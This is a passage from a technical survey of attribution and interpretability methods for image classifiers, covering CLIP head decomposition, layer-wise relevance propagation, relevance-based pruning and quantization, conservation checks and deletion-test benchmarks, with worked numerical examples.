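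In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) instead designed a hybrid for retinal photographs that produces a sparse evidence map for each class during its forward pass. It needs no relevance rules, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of the ordinary networks they compared it with. Like B-cos transformers, though, it cannot be used to explain a network already in use.

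## Credit to heads, layers and neurons

A heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to a logit, but not which parts of the network used them. Someone who wants to repair or shrink a classifier needs to divide that logit among heads, layers or neurons.

### Direct contributions

Because of the residual connections, the final class token in a plain vision transformer is the sum of everything the attention layers and perceptrons wrote to it:

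$$z_L^{\text{cls}} = z_0^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell,h,i} a_{\ell h i} + \sum_\ell m_\ell, \qquad a_{\ell h i} = \alpha_{\ell h i}\, W_{\ell h}\, \text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}^{i})$$

Here $\alpha_{\ell h i}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $W_{\ell h}$ combines that head's value and output matrices, and $m_\ell$ is what the perceptron adds. If we hold the last LayerNorm's standard deviation $\sigma$ fixed, as in the frozen linear map, the logit for class $c$ is

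$$f_c = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \tilde w_c^\top z_L^{\text{cls}} + \text{constant}$$

where $\tilde w_c$ is the class's weight vector after multiplying it by the LayerNorm's learned scale and subtracting its mean. Each term of the sum then has a direct contribution to the logit, such as $\tilde w_c^\top a_{\ell h i} / \sigma$. In the Base model there are 28,368 such terms for attention alone (12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens).

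Adding them up in different ways answers different questions. Here are the direct contributions of two heads that attend to two patches:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Patch total | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Each row total is one head's credit, and the column totals form a heatmap. "Patch 1" means the patch's token as input to the head, not just the patch's pixels.

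### What the heads of CLIP contribute

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this sum to CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a dog". Each head's contribution is a vector in the same space, so it can be compared with caption vectors too.

To find the layers that matter, they first replaced each component's term in the final sum with its average over ImageNet's validation images. Doing this for every perceptron at once lowered the Large model's accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing it for all attention layers except the last four also had little effect, but including those four reduced accuracy drastically.

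In this test, later layers still receive each component's original output. The test therefore shows that the perceptrons add little to the class token directly, but it doesn't show that the network would work without them.

To label the heads, Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan, an algorithm that takes 3,498 image descriptions generated by ChatGPT and a head's outputs on many images. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions, and repeats. The Large model still reached 72.8% accuracy when 60 descriptions represented each head in the last four layers and averages replaced everything else.

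Some heads have an obvious theme. The top five descriptions for one head were an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Others specialise in colours, letters or the number of objects. But Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role, and another head's list begins with "A bowl", "A bottle" and "Nostalgic pathways".

"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" uses the decomposition for segmentation by adding up each patch's contributions in the direction of the class caption and thresholding the result. It also subtracts the average map over all classes, which probably helps by removing what the classes have in common. The mIoU on ImageNet was 54.5, compared with 47.5 for Transformer Attribution.

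The second use was to remove a misleading cue. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, and classifiers tend to go by the background. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned locations and replaced their contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy (%) on the worst combination of bird and background:

| CLIP model | Unmodified | Ten random heads, best of five trials | Location heads |
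|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Large | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| Huge | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

On the Base model, the random trials account for more than half of the improvement, so the evidence that the labels picked out the right heads comes mainly from the Large model.

### Extending the decomposition to other transformers

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends this to other networks, which presents two obstacles. In a hierarchical transformer, a block's contribution may pass through patch merging, pooling and further normalizations before it reaches the output, and the details differ by architecture. Most image classifiers also lack a text encoder for labelling the contributions.

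The first algorithm, RepDecompose, starts at the final representation and works backward through the network's recorded operations. It carries the sum through linear operations and stops at nonlinear ones. The method needs no separate derivation for each architecture and worked on DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. The second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map for each component that takes its contribution into CLIP's space. It penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others, because such a map could make a minor feature of a component look like its main one.

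CompAlign's translation into text is rough. On DeiT, Balasubramanian and colleagues could check its labels against labels computed directly from the model's class vectors. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten labels matched, compared with 8% when all components shared one map.

The networks also differed in how they spread information over layers. Replacing the direct contributions of the last few layers with averages brought accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet. In the ImageNet-trained models, accuracy reached zero only after the contributions of more than half of the layers were replaced, and MaxViT's accuracy barely changed when those of its last four were. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded only weakly to any one feature, but combinations of them encoded it well. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore rank components by how strongly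 they relate to a feature rather than assigning each a fixed role.

They used this ranking on Waterbirds, replacing the contributions of the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, including from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, from 83.4% to 87.1% in Swin and from 77.7% to 81.4% in MaxViT. The method has a clear limitation for hybrids because it treats a convolutional block as a single unit and does not divide its contribution by position or channel.

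Later work mostly refines the units or the labels. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output of the convolutional version of CLIP, which ends in one attention layer, into contributions from pairs of a neuron and a head. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels heads from their weight matrices alone. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a separate encoder on each head's output to break it into sparse features, which should help with heads that have no single theme. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses what each patch adds to the class token as a local feature that can be matched with text.

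Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition for a fairness audit in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. The CLIP model they audited classified 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. They looked for heads whose output was closer to words for a gender than to the occupation, and found four in the last layers. Averaging out these heads lowered a measure of association between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42%. Averaging out random heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

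That is a reduction of only 5%, and Yasser and colleagues chose the selection thresholds using the same measure. The effect on age bias was weaker and less consistent. Most of the bias evidently lies outside the four heads, or reaches the output by routes that direct contributions do not capture.

### Direct credit and credit along all paths

A component can also affect the output through later components. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit and also feeds head B in a later layer. B adds 3, of which 2 depends on A's output. Direct credit is 1 for A and 3 for B. LRP computes credit along all paths, so A gets 1 directly plus 2 through B, for a total of 3.

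B still has a relevance of 3, so the two heads' relevances add up to 6 for a logit of 4. The 2 points that travel from A through B count once at each head. Relevance therefore adds up only across units that lie side by side:

| Where we add up the relevance | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| At head A's layer | Head A 3, everything else 1 | 4 |
| At head B's layer | Head B 3, everything else 1 | 4 |
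| Heads A and B together | 3 and 3 | 6 |

"Everything else" includes what bypasses the layer through the residual connection. At B's layer, this is the 1 point that A has already written to the class token. The relevances of a layer's heads therefore do not generally sum to the logit on their own, and adding everything else gives only an approximate total when biases or the softmax absorb relevance. Direct contributions can be added across all layers without double counting because each term is the last step before the output.

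Researchers have long used LRP to compare the relevance of heads within a layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for a language transformer by stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest.

Direct credit measures what a head wrote to the output, which is what TextSpan needs. Credit along all paths is better for judging how much the logit depended on a head, and it can give credit to early layers that write almost nothing directly to the output. However, credit along all paths depends on the propagation rule. If A affected B only by changing where B attends, CP-LRP would assign A none of those 2 points.

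*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) traces each perceptron neuron's effect on the output through the attention heads of later layers. The neurons with the largest effects were in fairly late layers, and each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. An average over many images can therefore make a neuron look unimportant even if it is decisive for a few.

### Neurons and concepts

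LRP computes a relevance score for every neuron as it propagates relevance back to the pixels, so crediting neurons needs no extra computation. In a convolutional network, the usual unit is a channel, which applies one filter at every position. A channel's relevance is the sum of the scores at all its positions.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces the relevance of these units back to the image. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs the usual backward pass to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all channels but one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the class score through that channel. In one of the paper's examples, a fur channel was more relevant to "dog" than an eye channel, which was not obvious from the ordinary heatmap.

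For example, suppose the "dog" logit is 5 and the channels in one layer have relevances of 3 for fur, 1.5 for eyes and 0.5 for everything else. If the remaining layers conserve relevance, the fur heatmap sums to 3 and the eye heatmap to 1.5. The standard rules pass back relevance in proportion to what they receive, so CRP splits the ordinary heatmap into channel heatmaps that add up to it.

According to the CRP paper, relevance shows how much a channel mattered and where, but not what it encodes. Someone still has to look at example images to choose names like "fur" and "eye". The method can be useful even without names. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network for DNA sequences, to compare which bases feed the same unit when the network makes predictions for different cell types.

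In a vision transformer, the closest equivalent of a channel is a hidden neuron in a perceptron, with its relevance summed over tokens. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both assign relevance to these neurons, so the masking step can also be applied to them. However, much of the relevance bypasses any given perceptron through the residual connection. The neuron maps of one block therefore account only for the relevance that passed through that block's perceptron, whereas the channel maps of one layer in a convolutional network without skip connections account for the whole logit. The same concept may also appear again in other blocks.

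*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) produces concept maps for a DINOv3 vision transformer by starting the backward pass from the features of training images that define a concept. It passes relevance to the pixels with CP-LRP, which conserved relevance much better on this network than passing it through the softmax. The maps for one test image were often nearly identical across training images, because similar features give the backward pass nearly the same starting point. This approach explains a concept present at the end of the network, whereas CRP can select a unit in the middle.

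### Pruning and quantization by relevance

If relevance measures how much a component contributes, removing the least relevant components should do little harm. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, tested this on the Base vision transformer, which has 144 heads and 46,080 neurons in its linear layers. They averaged each component's relevance over a set of reference images and removed components in order, without retraining. Removing those with relevance near zero first worked best. Components with strongly negative relevance affect the output, so removing them first is risky.

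On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they could remove about 20% of the heads or neurons without meaningful loss. To get clearer differences between methods, they reduced the task to three classes. The table gives the largest share of components they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 3 points:

| Order of removal | Neurons (%) | Heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
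| LRP, with rules tuned for pruning | 57 | 66 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 49 | 64 |
| LRP, rules recommended for heatmaps | 51 | 51 |
| LRP, positive relevance only | 48 | 44 |
| Integrated gradients | 33 | 39 |
| Random | 26 | 47 |

The first row has an advantage because Hatefi and colleagues tuned its rules on the same kind of test. The epsilon rule clearly beat random removal without such tuning, which is good evidence that relevance identifies dispensable parts, at least with a suitable rule. Two of the other methods did worse than random removal on heads, although for positive-only LRP the difference is within the uncertainty.

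The epsilon rule does better here than its noisy pixel maps would lead one to expect. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the middle of the network is less noisy, and that summing over a whole component cancels much of the remaining noise. The rules recommended for heatmaps, which come from the AttnLRP work, did well in deletion tests on images, but the share of heads that could be removed was 13 points lower with them than with the epsilon rule. A good score on pixels therefore does not show that a method ranks components well, or vice versa.

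*LRP-QViT* (Ranjan and Savakis, 2024) uses relevance to choose how many bits each layer gets in quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. It scores each layer by averaging the positive products of relevance and gradient, as in Transformer Attribution, over 50,000 images. For the Base vision transformer, a uniform 4 bits gave 73.5% accuracy, while varying the bits by layer with a target average of 4 gave 75.4%. At 6 bits, the difference almost disappeared (83.83% against 83.87%).

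The improvement is a weaker test of relevance than it appears, because Ranjan and Savakis gave the first two blocks an extra bit by hand. Relevance only determined which other layers lost one bit to compensate.

| Bits | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | Swin-S accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 everywhere | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| 5 in the first two blocks, 4 elsewhere | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| 5 in the first two blocks, fewer in low-scoring layers elsewhere | 72.8 | 81.4 |
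| Full precision | 79.9 | 83.2 |

The extra bits raised DeiT-S by 4.9 points, and taking bits from low-scoring layers removed 2.8 points of that gain. Taking the same number of bits from random layers might have removed more, but Ranjan and Savakis do not report that comparison.

The table also shows that direct credit reveals little about the importance of early layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the first few layers contribute almost nothing directly in any of their models, including a larger DeiT. Yet one extra bit in the first two blocks matters a great deal, because every later block depends on their output.

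### When other components compensate

Pruning a component from the running network changes the input to later components, which may respond to the change. In language models, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, a later one appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the measurement with a head that directly contributes 0.5 to a logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other components have made up 0.3. Relying on removal alone would therefore underestimate what the head normally contributes.

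The backups are also easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components that compensate for a weakened signal were already opposing it, rather than switching on only when it weakened. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the main signal in steps and measured how other components responded. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

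This distinction affects whether a head's credit predicts what happens when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit and a later component always subtracts a quarter of that, so the logit is 3. Removing the head lowers the logit by 3. The head's direct credit is 4, but its credit along all paths is 4 − 1 = 3, which matches the drop. If the later component instead contributes nothing until the head is removed and then adds 1, the logit falls from 4 to 1. Both kinds of credit are then 4, and neither matches the drop of 3. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, relevance along all paths should match the effect of removal better than direct contributions do, provided the propagation rule covers the route by which the later component responds. Their evidence comes from language models, so this remains to be tested on images.

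Kousar and Zia (2026) raise a further problem for image models in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a hybrid that combines convolution, attention and Mamba layers, which process tokens in sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one attention or Mamba layer at a time with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet. They then repeated the test with a change of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its entries so that it no longer matched what the layer had computed.

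In the smallest MambaVision, removing a layer lowered the score by 0.34 points on average, and shuffling the layer's change instead lowered it by almost the same amount. The loss therefore mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at that position, rather than what the layer had contributed. In DeiT-S, the two losses often differed, though not always in the expected direction. Removing its first attention layer lowered the score by 1.4 points, while shuffling that layer's change lowered it by 10.1.

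The losses from removing MambaVision's six attention layers individually add up to about 3 points, but removing all six together caused a loss of 20.6 points, or 7 times as much. Shuffled changes to all six caused a loss only 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects, so most of the extra loss from removal came from what the layers had computed. A decomposition that assigned these layers a large share of the logit would look wrong if checked by removing one layer at a time. Removing groups of components, with random groups and shuffled changes for comparison, is a fairer test.

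## What a conserved total does and does not show

Many of the methods described so far are designed to produce relevance that adds up to the logit, and some of their inventors treat a correct total as a test of validity. *HiLRP* argues this most fully. A conserved map has the same units as the prediction, so a patch with a relevance of 3 accounts for 3 points of a logit of 8, under the rule that produced the map. Unlike a ranking of patches, the map therefore supports arithmetic. A user can add up the values over a dog's head, compare them between two images, or subtract the map for "dog" from the map for "cat" to see where the difference between the two logits came from.

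Whether a map shows evidence against a class depends on the propagation rule, not on whether the total is conserved. If 10 points of relevance favor "cat" and 2 count against it, a signed map can show both. The z-plus rule also conserves the total of 8, but its map would show 8 points in favor and none against.

The most practical argument for checking conservation is that a wrong total can expose a software error that a localization test misses, such as the unmodified normalization layers described earlier.

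A correct total is less informative than a wrong one because it is easy to achieve. A method that gives the whole logit to the top-left pixel conserves relevance for every network and every image. If it also gives everything to the first unit in each layer, it conserves relevance layer by layer. Multiplying any map with a nonzero sum by the logit and dividing by that sum also makes it conserve relevance.

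### Measured totals

Mehri and colleagues measured how inaccurate the totals are in practice. Their completeness error is the absolute difference between the predicted class's logit and the sum of the map, averaged over 100 ImageNet images. The table lists it with their deletion score, for which higher is better and random maps average 25.4. The averages cover seven large or recent models.

| Method | Error, ViT-L | Error, EVA2-S | Average error | Average deletion score |
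|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| AttnLRP | 11.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DecompX, without biases | 11.3 | 911.2 | 199.1 | 42.0 |
| CP-LRP | 29.5 | 1,233.1 | 216.1 | 39.8 |
| FullGrad | 11.4 | 9.5 | 11.0 | – |
| FullGrad with LibraGrad | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The errors are in logit points. A blank map would have an error equal to the logit, so errors in the hundreds mean the totals were many times too large. The zeros in the last row follow from a proof. Mehri and colleagues rightly use them to confirm that the software is correct, but the zeros are not evidence of a better map.

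Among the five methods with a deletion score, the two with the smallest average errors have the lowest scores. Integrated gradients has less than half of AttnLRP's error but does much worse at deletion. Its error is a little surprising, because in theory its attributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and a baseline. In practice, it averages gradients at 50 points between the two. LayerNorm's output hardly changes along a straight line from zero except very close to zero, and a fixed number of steps misses that short stretch.

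The comparison is not quite fair to the other methods, because FullGrad counts bias contributions and most of the others do not. DecompX without biases follows nearly the same frozen map as LibraGrad, so its error of 11.3 on ViT-L may consist largely of bias contributions. An extra row for LibraGrad's gradient times input, which also omits the biases, would have been useful. Biases matter much less for ranking patches. Leaving them out of LibraGrad's summed maps on EVA2-S lowered the deletion score only from 71.7 to 71.5.

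These results also conflict with *HiLRP*, where CP-LRP conserved more of the total than AttnLRP. The difference probably comes from the implementations, since the original CP-LRP, unlike HiLRP, had no special rule for GELU. It also had no rule for the self-gating in EVA2-S, where double-counting can compound over the blocks. A completeness error therefore describes one implementation on one network rather than the method in general.

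Still, repairing the cause of a bad total can greatly improve a map. LibraGrad raised the average deletion score of gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1. In the ablation on EVA2-S, leaving LayerNorm unrepaired lowered the score of the summed maps from 71.7 to 49.9, more than leaving out any other single repair.

### Maps that ignore the class

A relevance map can conserve its total exactly and still not depend on the class it is meant to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced this problem to the z-plus rule, which multiplies relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into the same map, apart from its scale, and normalizing the heatmap for display removes the scale.

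For example, suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. "Cat" starts with all its relevance in the first unit and "dog" with all of it in the second:

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
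| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The total is 1 in every row. Negative shares can keep the maps for the two classes different. If the first unit passed on 160% and −60% instead, the total would still be 1, but the difference between the two maps would grow by a fifth in each layer.

Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on 200 images with three convolutional networks. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and compared the directions of the two results as they moved towards the input. Under the z-plus rule, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. It also reached at least 0.99 under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so allowing some negative shares does not always prevent convergence. The directions did not converge in this way under the epsilon rule. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian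 cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

Using the epsilon rule in the last, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions helped only partly. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged.

A map can pass a localization test even if it hardly depends on the answer being explained. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about images of simple coloured shapes. The z-plus maps highlighted the object the question was about, but hardly changed when computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one. They did change with the question, because this network combines the question with the image features early enough to alter the activations the rule uses.

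Neither paper tested transformers, and the result applies less directly to them. The usual rules for transformers, such as the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$, keep negative shares. A perceptron also works on each token separately, so it can make the pattern inside a token independent of the class without equalising the amounts that different tokens receive. The risk should increase with $\gamma$, because a larger $\gamma$ brings the gamma rule closer to the z-plus rule.

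The grid test provides some direct evidence of whether maps depend on the class, because maps that ignored it would score 25% on average. AttnLRP scores 58.4% on ViT-B, so its maps clearly depend on the class there, but it scores only 37.5% on DINO-B, which is closer to chance.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more general check in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compares the new maps with the original. Randomizing the weights changes the prediction, so a map that explains the prediction should change too.

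When Sixt and colleagues ran this check on VGG-16, the gradient-based maps changed, but maps from the converging rules stayed nearly identical even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes the rank-one explanation for this and argues that the maps come to align with the input as they pass down the layers. On that account, randomizing weights changes a map only if it breaks the alignment. The cause matters for designing better rules, but under either explanation the maps contain little information about the later layers.

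In 2023, Binder and colleagues replied that the randomization check is a poor way to rank methods, for two reasons. First, a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would pass easily, because its maps would never resemble each other. Second, the randomized network keeps some of its original behavior, because randomizing from the top leaves the earlier activations unchanged. If two hidden units have activations of 10 and 0.1, and the output weights are redrawn from a normal distribution, the first unit still makes the larger contribution about 99% of the time, so a faithful map should still favor it. Residual connections probably strengthen this effect in transformers, since they carry early activations past the randomized blocks.

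The objection is convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it does not justify a map that stays the same for every class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* also notes that many methods that are insensitive to the weights do well when tested by hiding parts of the image. A practitioner may be content to use such a method to find the object, but should not use it to explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

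Attention rollout for transformers fails the first step of the randomization check. No experiment is needed to show this, because randomizing the class weights changes every logit but leaves the rollout map exactly the same. *HiLRP* reports that its own maps pass the check and so depend on the learned weights. One would expect a variant of gradient times input to pass, and given Binder and colleagues' first objection, passing is only a minimum requirement.

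### The choice of reference point

Many attribution rules conserve the total. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to narrow the choice by deriving the rules from root points, which serve as reference inputs. Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory does not restrict these points enough to justify one rule over another.

"A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition" proves that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the layer-by-layer procedure in a ReLU network reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that the theory was meant to improve on.

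If the root points move with the input, almost any result is possible. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ copies an input of 2. One user fixes the root at 1, and another always places it at $h - 1$. Both roots equal 1 for this input, so both give the unit a relevance of 1. The next step differentiates that relevance with respect to the input. With the fixed root, the relevance is $h - 1$ and its derivative is 1, so the unit passes relevance on to the input. With the moving root, the relevance is always 1 and its derivative is 0, so the unit passes none on.

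The usual rules also break a condition of the theory. In a ReLU network, a root must lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the gradient is the same at both points and along some path between them. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network. Under the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 39% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. About 14% gave the same network output as the input, so they could not account for any of that output. A larger trained network might behave differently, though Sixt and Landgraf expect it to do worse because it has many more linear regions.

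These proofs cover ReLU networks. Extending the procedure to smooth functions such as GELU introduces higher derivatives with every layer, so switching to transformers does not avoid the problem. The newer rules for transformers avoid the full procedure but still involve choosing a reference, as in AttnLRP's treatment of LayerNorm.

*HiLRP* discusses a related result by Li, Liang and Zheng, whose WB-LRP (2025) examines the baseline implied by each LRP rule. They report that the baselines behind existing rules ignore either the network's weights or the image's features, and that making the baseline depend on the weights changes which evidence gets credit. In the unit from the background section, changing the reference was enough to turn the second input's share from negative to positive.

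Their analysis concerns simpler networks than hierarchical transformers, but the problem seems general. It would help if authors stated the reference along with the rule, since "this patch contributed 3 points" is incomplete without the reference.

### What a share implies

Even with an agreed reference, a share describes how the network calculates its output, not how the input relates to the target in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and many other methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but help the model cancel noise. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus glare, another records only the glare, and the model subtracts the second from the first. With a brightness of 3 and glare of 2, the pixels are 5 and 2, and the shares are 5 and −2, which correctly add up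 to 3. But the −2 does not mean that glare is evidence against the object. The criticism is fair when heatmaps are used to learn about a disease, but matters less when they are used to check what the network does.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a deeper objection, which concerns the network itself. They consider attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if it handles a sum of single-feature functions by treating each function separately. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

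Even with a single feature, a complete attribution does not show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 over this range. Another's rises from 0 to a peak of 3 shortly before the actual input, then falls through 2 at the input itself. Any complete method must assign the feature 2 in both cases, yet a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second.

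The theorem generalises this. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model with both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same. This is a worst-case result, and attributions could be more informative for trained networks. But in experiments with convolutional networks on images, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients did no better on images, although they sometimes did on simple tabular data. The image experiments tested individual pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so questions about whole patches may be easier to answer.

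The theorem does not directly cover LRP. It assumes that an attribution depends only on the function a model computes, but merging a BatchNorm layer can change an LRP map without changing any output. LRP also gives part of the total to biases, which are not features. These are technical exceptions, and the underlying difficulty remains for transformers. As in the earlier examples, a patch's share can still differ from the drop in output when the patch is removed, and no adjustment of the total would fix that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on suitably changed inputs to find out.

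## Tests that remove parts of the image

These tests remove parts of the image in the order an attribution map ranks them and run the network on what remains. If the map reflects what the network used, removing the top-ranked parts should lower the score quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked parts should barely affect it. Researchers have used such tests to compare most of the methods described so far. The tests need no labelled objects, but their results depend on several settings that differ between papers.

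### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the ranked parts one after another with a neutral fill, such as gray, and records the output after each step. Papers usually report the average height of the resulting curve as the area under it:

$$A = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parts and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, which add 5, 3, 1 and −1 to the "cat" logit, and a filled-in patch adds nothing. The intact image has a logit of 8. A map that ranks the patches correctly gives these curves:

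| Order of removal | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Least important first | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

A good map has a low average in the first row and a high one in the second. The area between the two curves is 6 − 2 = 4. A map with the reverse ranking would score −4, and random rankings average 0 because every order is as likely as its reverse.

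An insertion test starts from the filled-in image and puts the parts back. Adding A, B, C and D in turn gives 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8, which is the second row read backwards. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this equivalence holds in general, so "insertion minus deletion", the score used for GradSkip, is the area between the two deletion curves. The equivalence fails if the two tests use different fills, such as a blurred image for insertion and gray for deletion.

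### Settings that change the result

Some papers track the logit, and others track accuracy, meaning how often the classifier still gives its original answer. Suppose the strongest competing class has a fixed logit of 4, so the answer remains "cat" while the "cat" logit is above 4. The table compares three rankings when the most important patch goes first:

| Order of removal | Average logit | Steps with the answer "cat" |
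|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 2.0 | 1 of 5 |
| A, C, B, D | 2.4 | 1 of 5 |
| B, A, C, D | 2.4 | 2 of 5 |

The two wrong rankings score equally badly on the logit, but one of them scores as well as the correct ranking on accuracy, because accuracy doesn't measure what happens after the answer has changed. Accuracy also can't rise above its starting value of 100%, so a map doesn't score any better for showing that patch D counts against "cat", even though removing D raises the logit from 8 to 9.

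The size of the removed parts also matters. Removing 10% of the pixels, spread evenly, takes about 26 of the 256 pixels from each 16 × 16 patch, so every patch token still carries most of its information. Removing 10% of the patches eliminates about 20 tokens and leaves the others untouched. A plain vision transformer can drop tokens from the sequence, so it needs no fill. Swin and convolutional networks need the full grid, so the tester has to choose a fill.

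No fill is neutral for every image. Gray is almost invisible against an overcast sky but creates a strong edge in the middle of a red car. The fill can also favour certain methods. Gradient times input gives no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. If the test also uses zero as its fill, removing that pixel changes nothing, so the pixel's score matches the test result by construction. Most LRP rules also give zero-valued pixels no relevance when applied at the input. GenAtt gives one score to a whole patch, so it can't benefit in this way.

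A half-gray photograph is unlike anything in the usual training data, so the logit may drop because the network lost evidence or merely because the image is unfamiliar. Removing pixels can also add information, since a map that selects exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to retrain the network on the masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network is not the one that the map was meant to explain.

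### Combining the two orders

When attribution methods are ranked using only one order of removal, the ranking can change with what replaces the removed parts. To separate this effect from the quality of the map, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, proposed a score called symmetric relevance gain, which is the area between the curves for the two orders of removal. They reported consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling in the missing parts.

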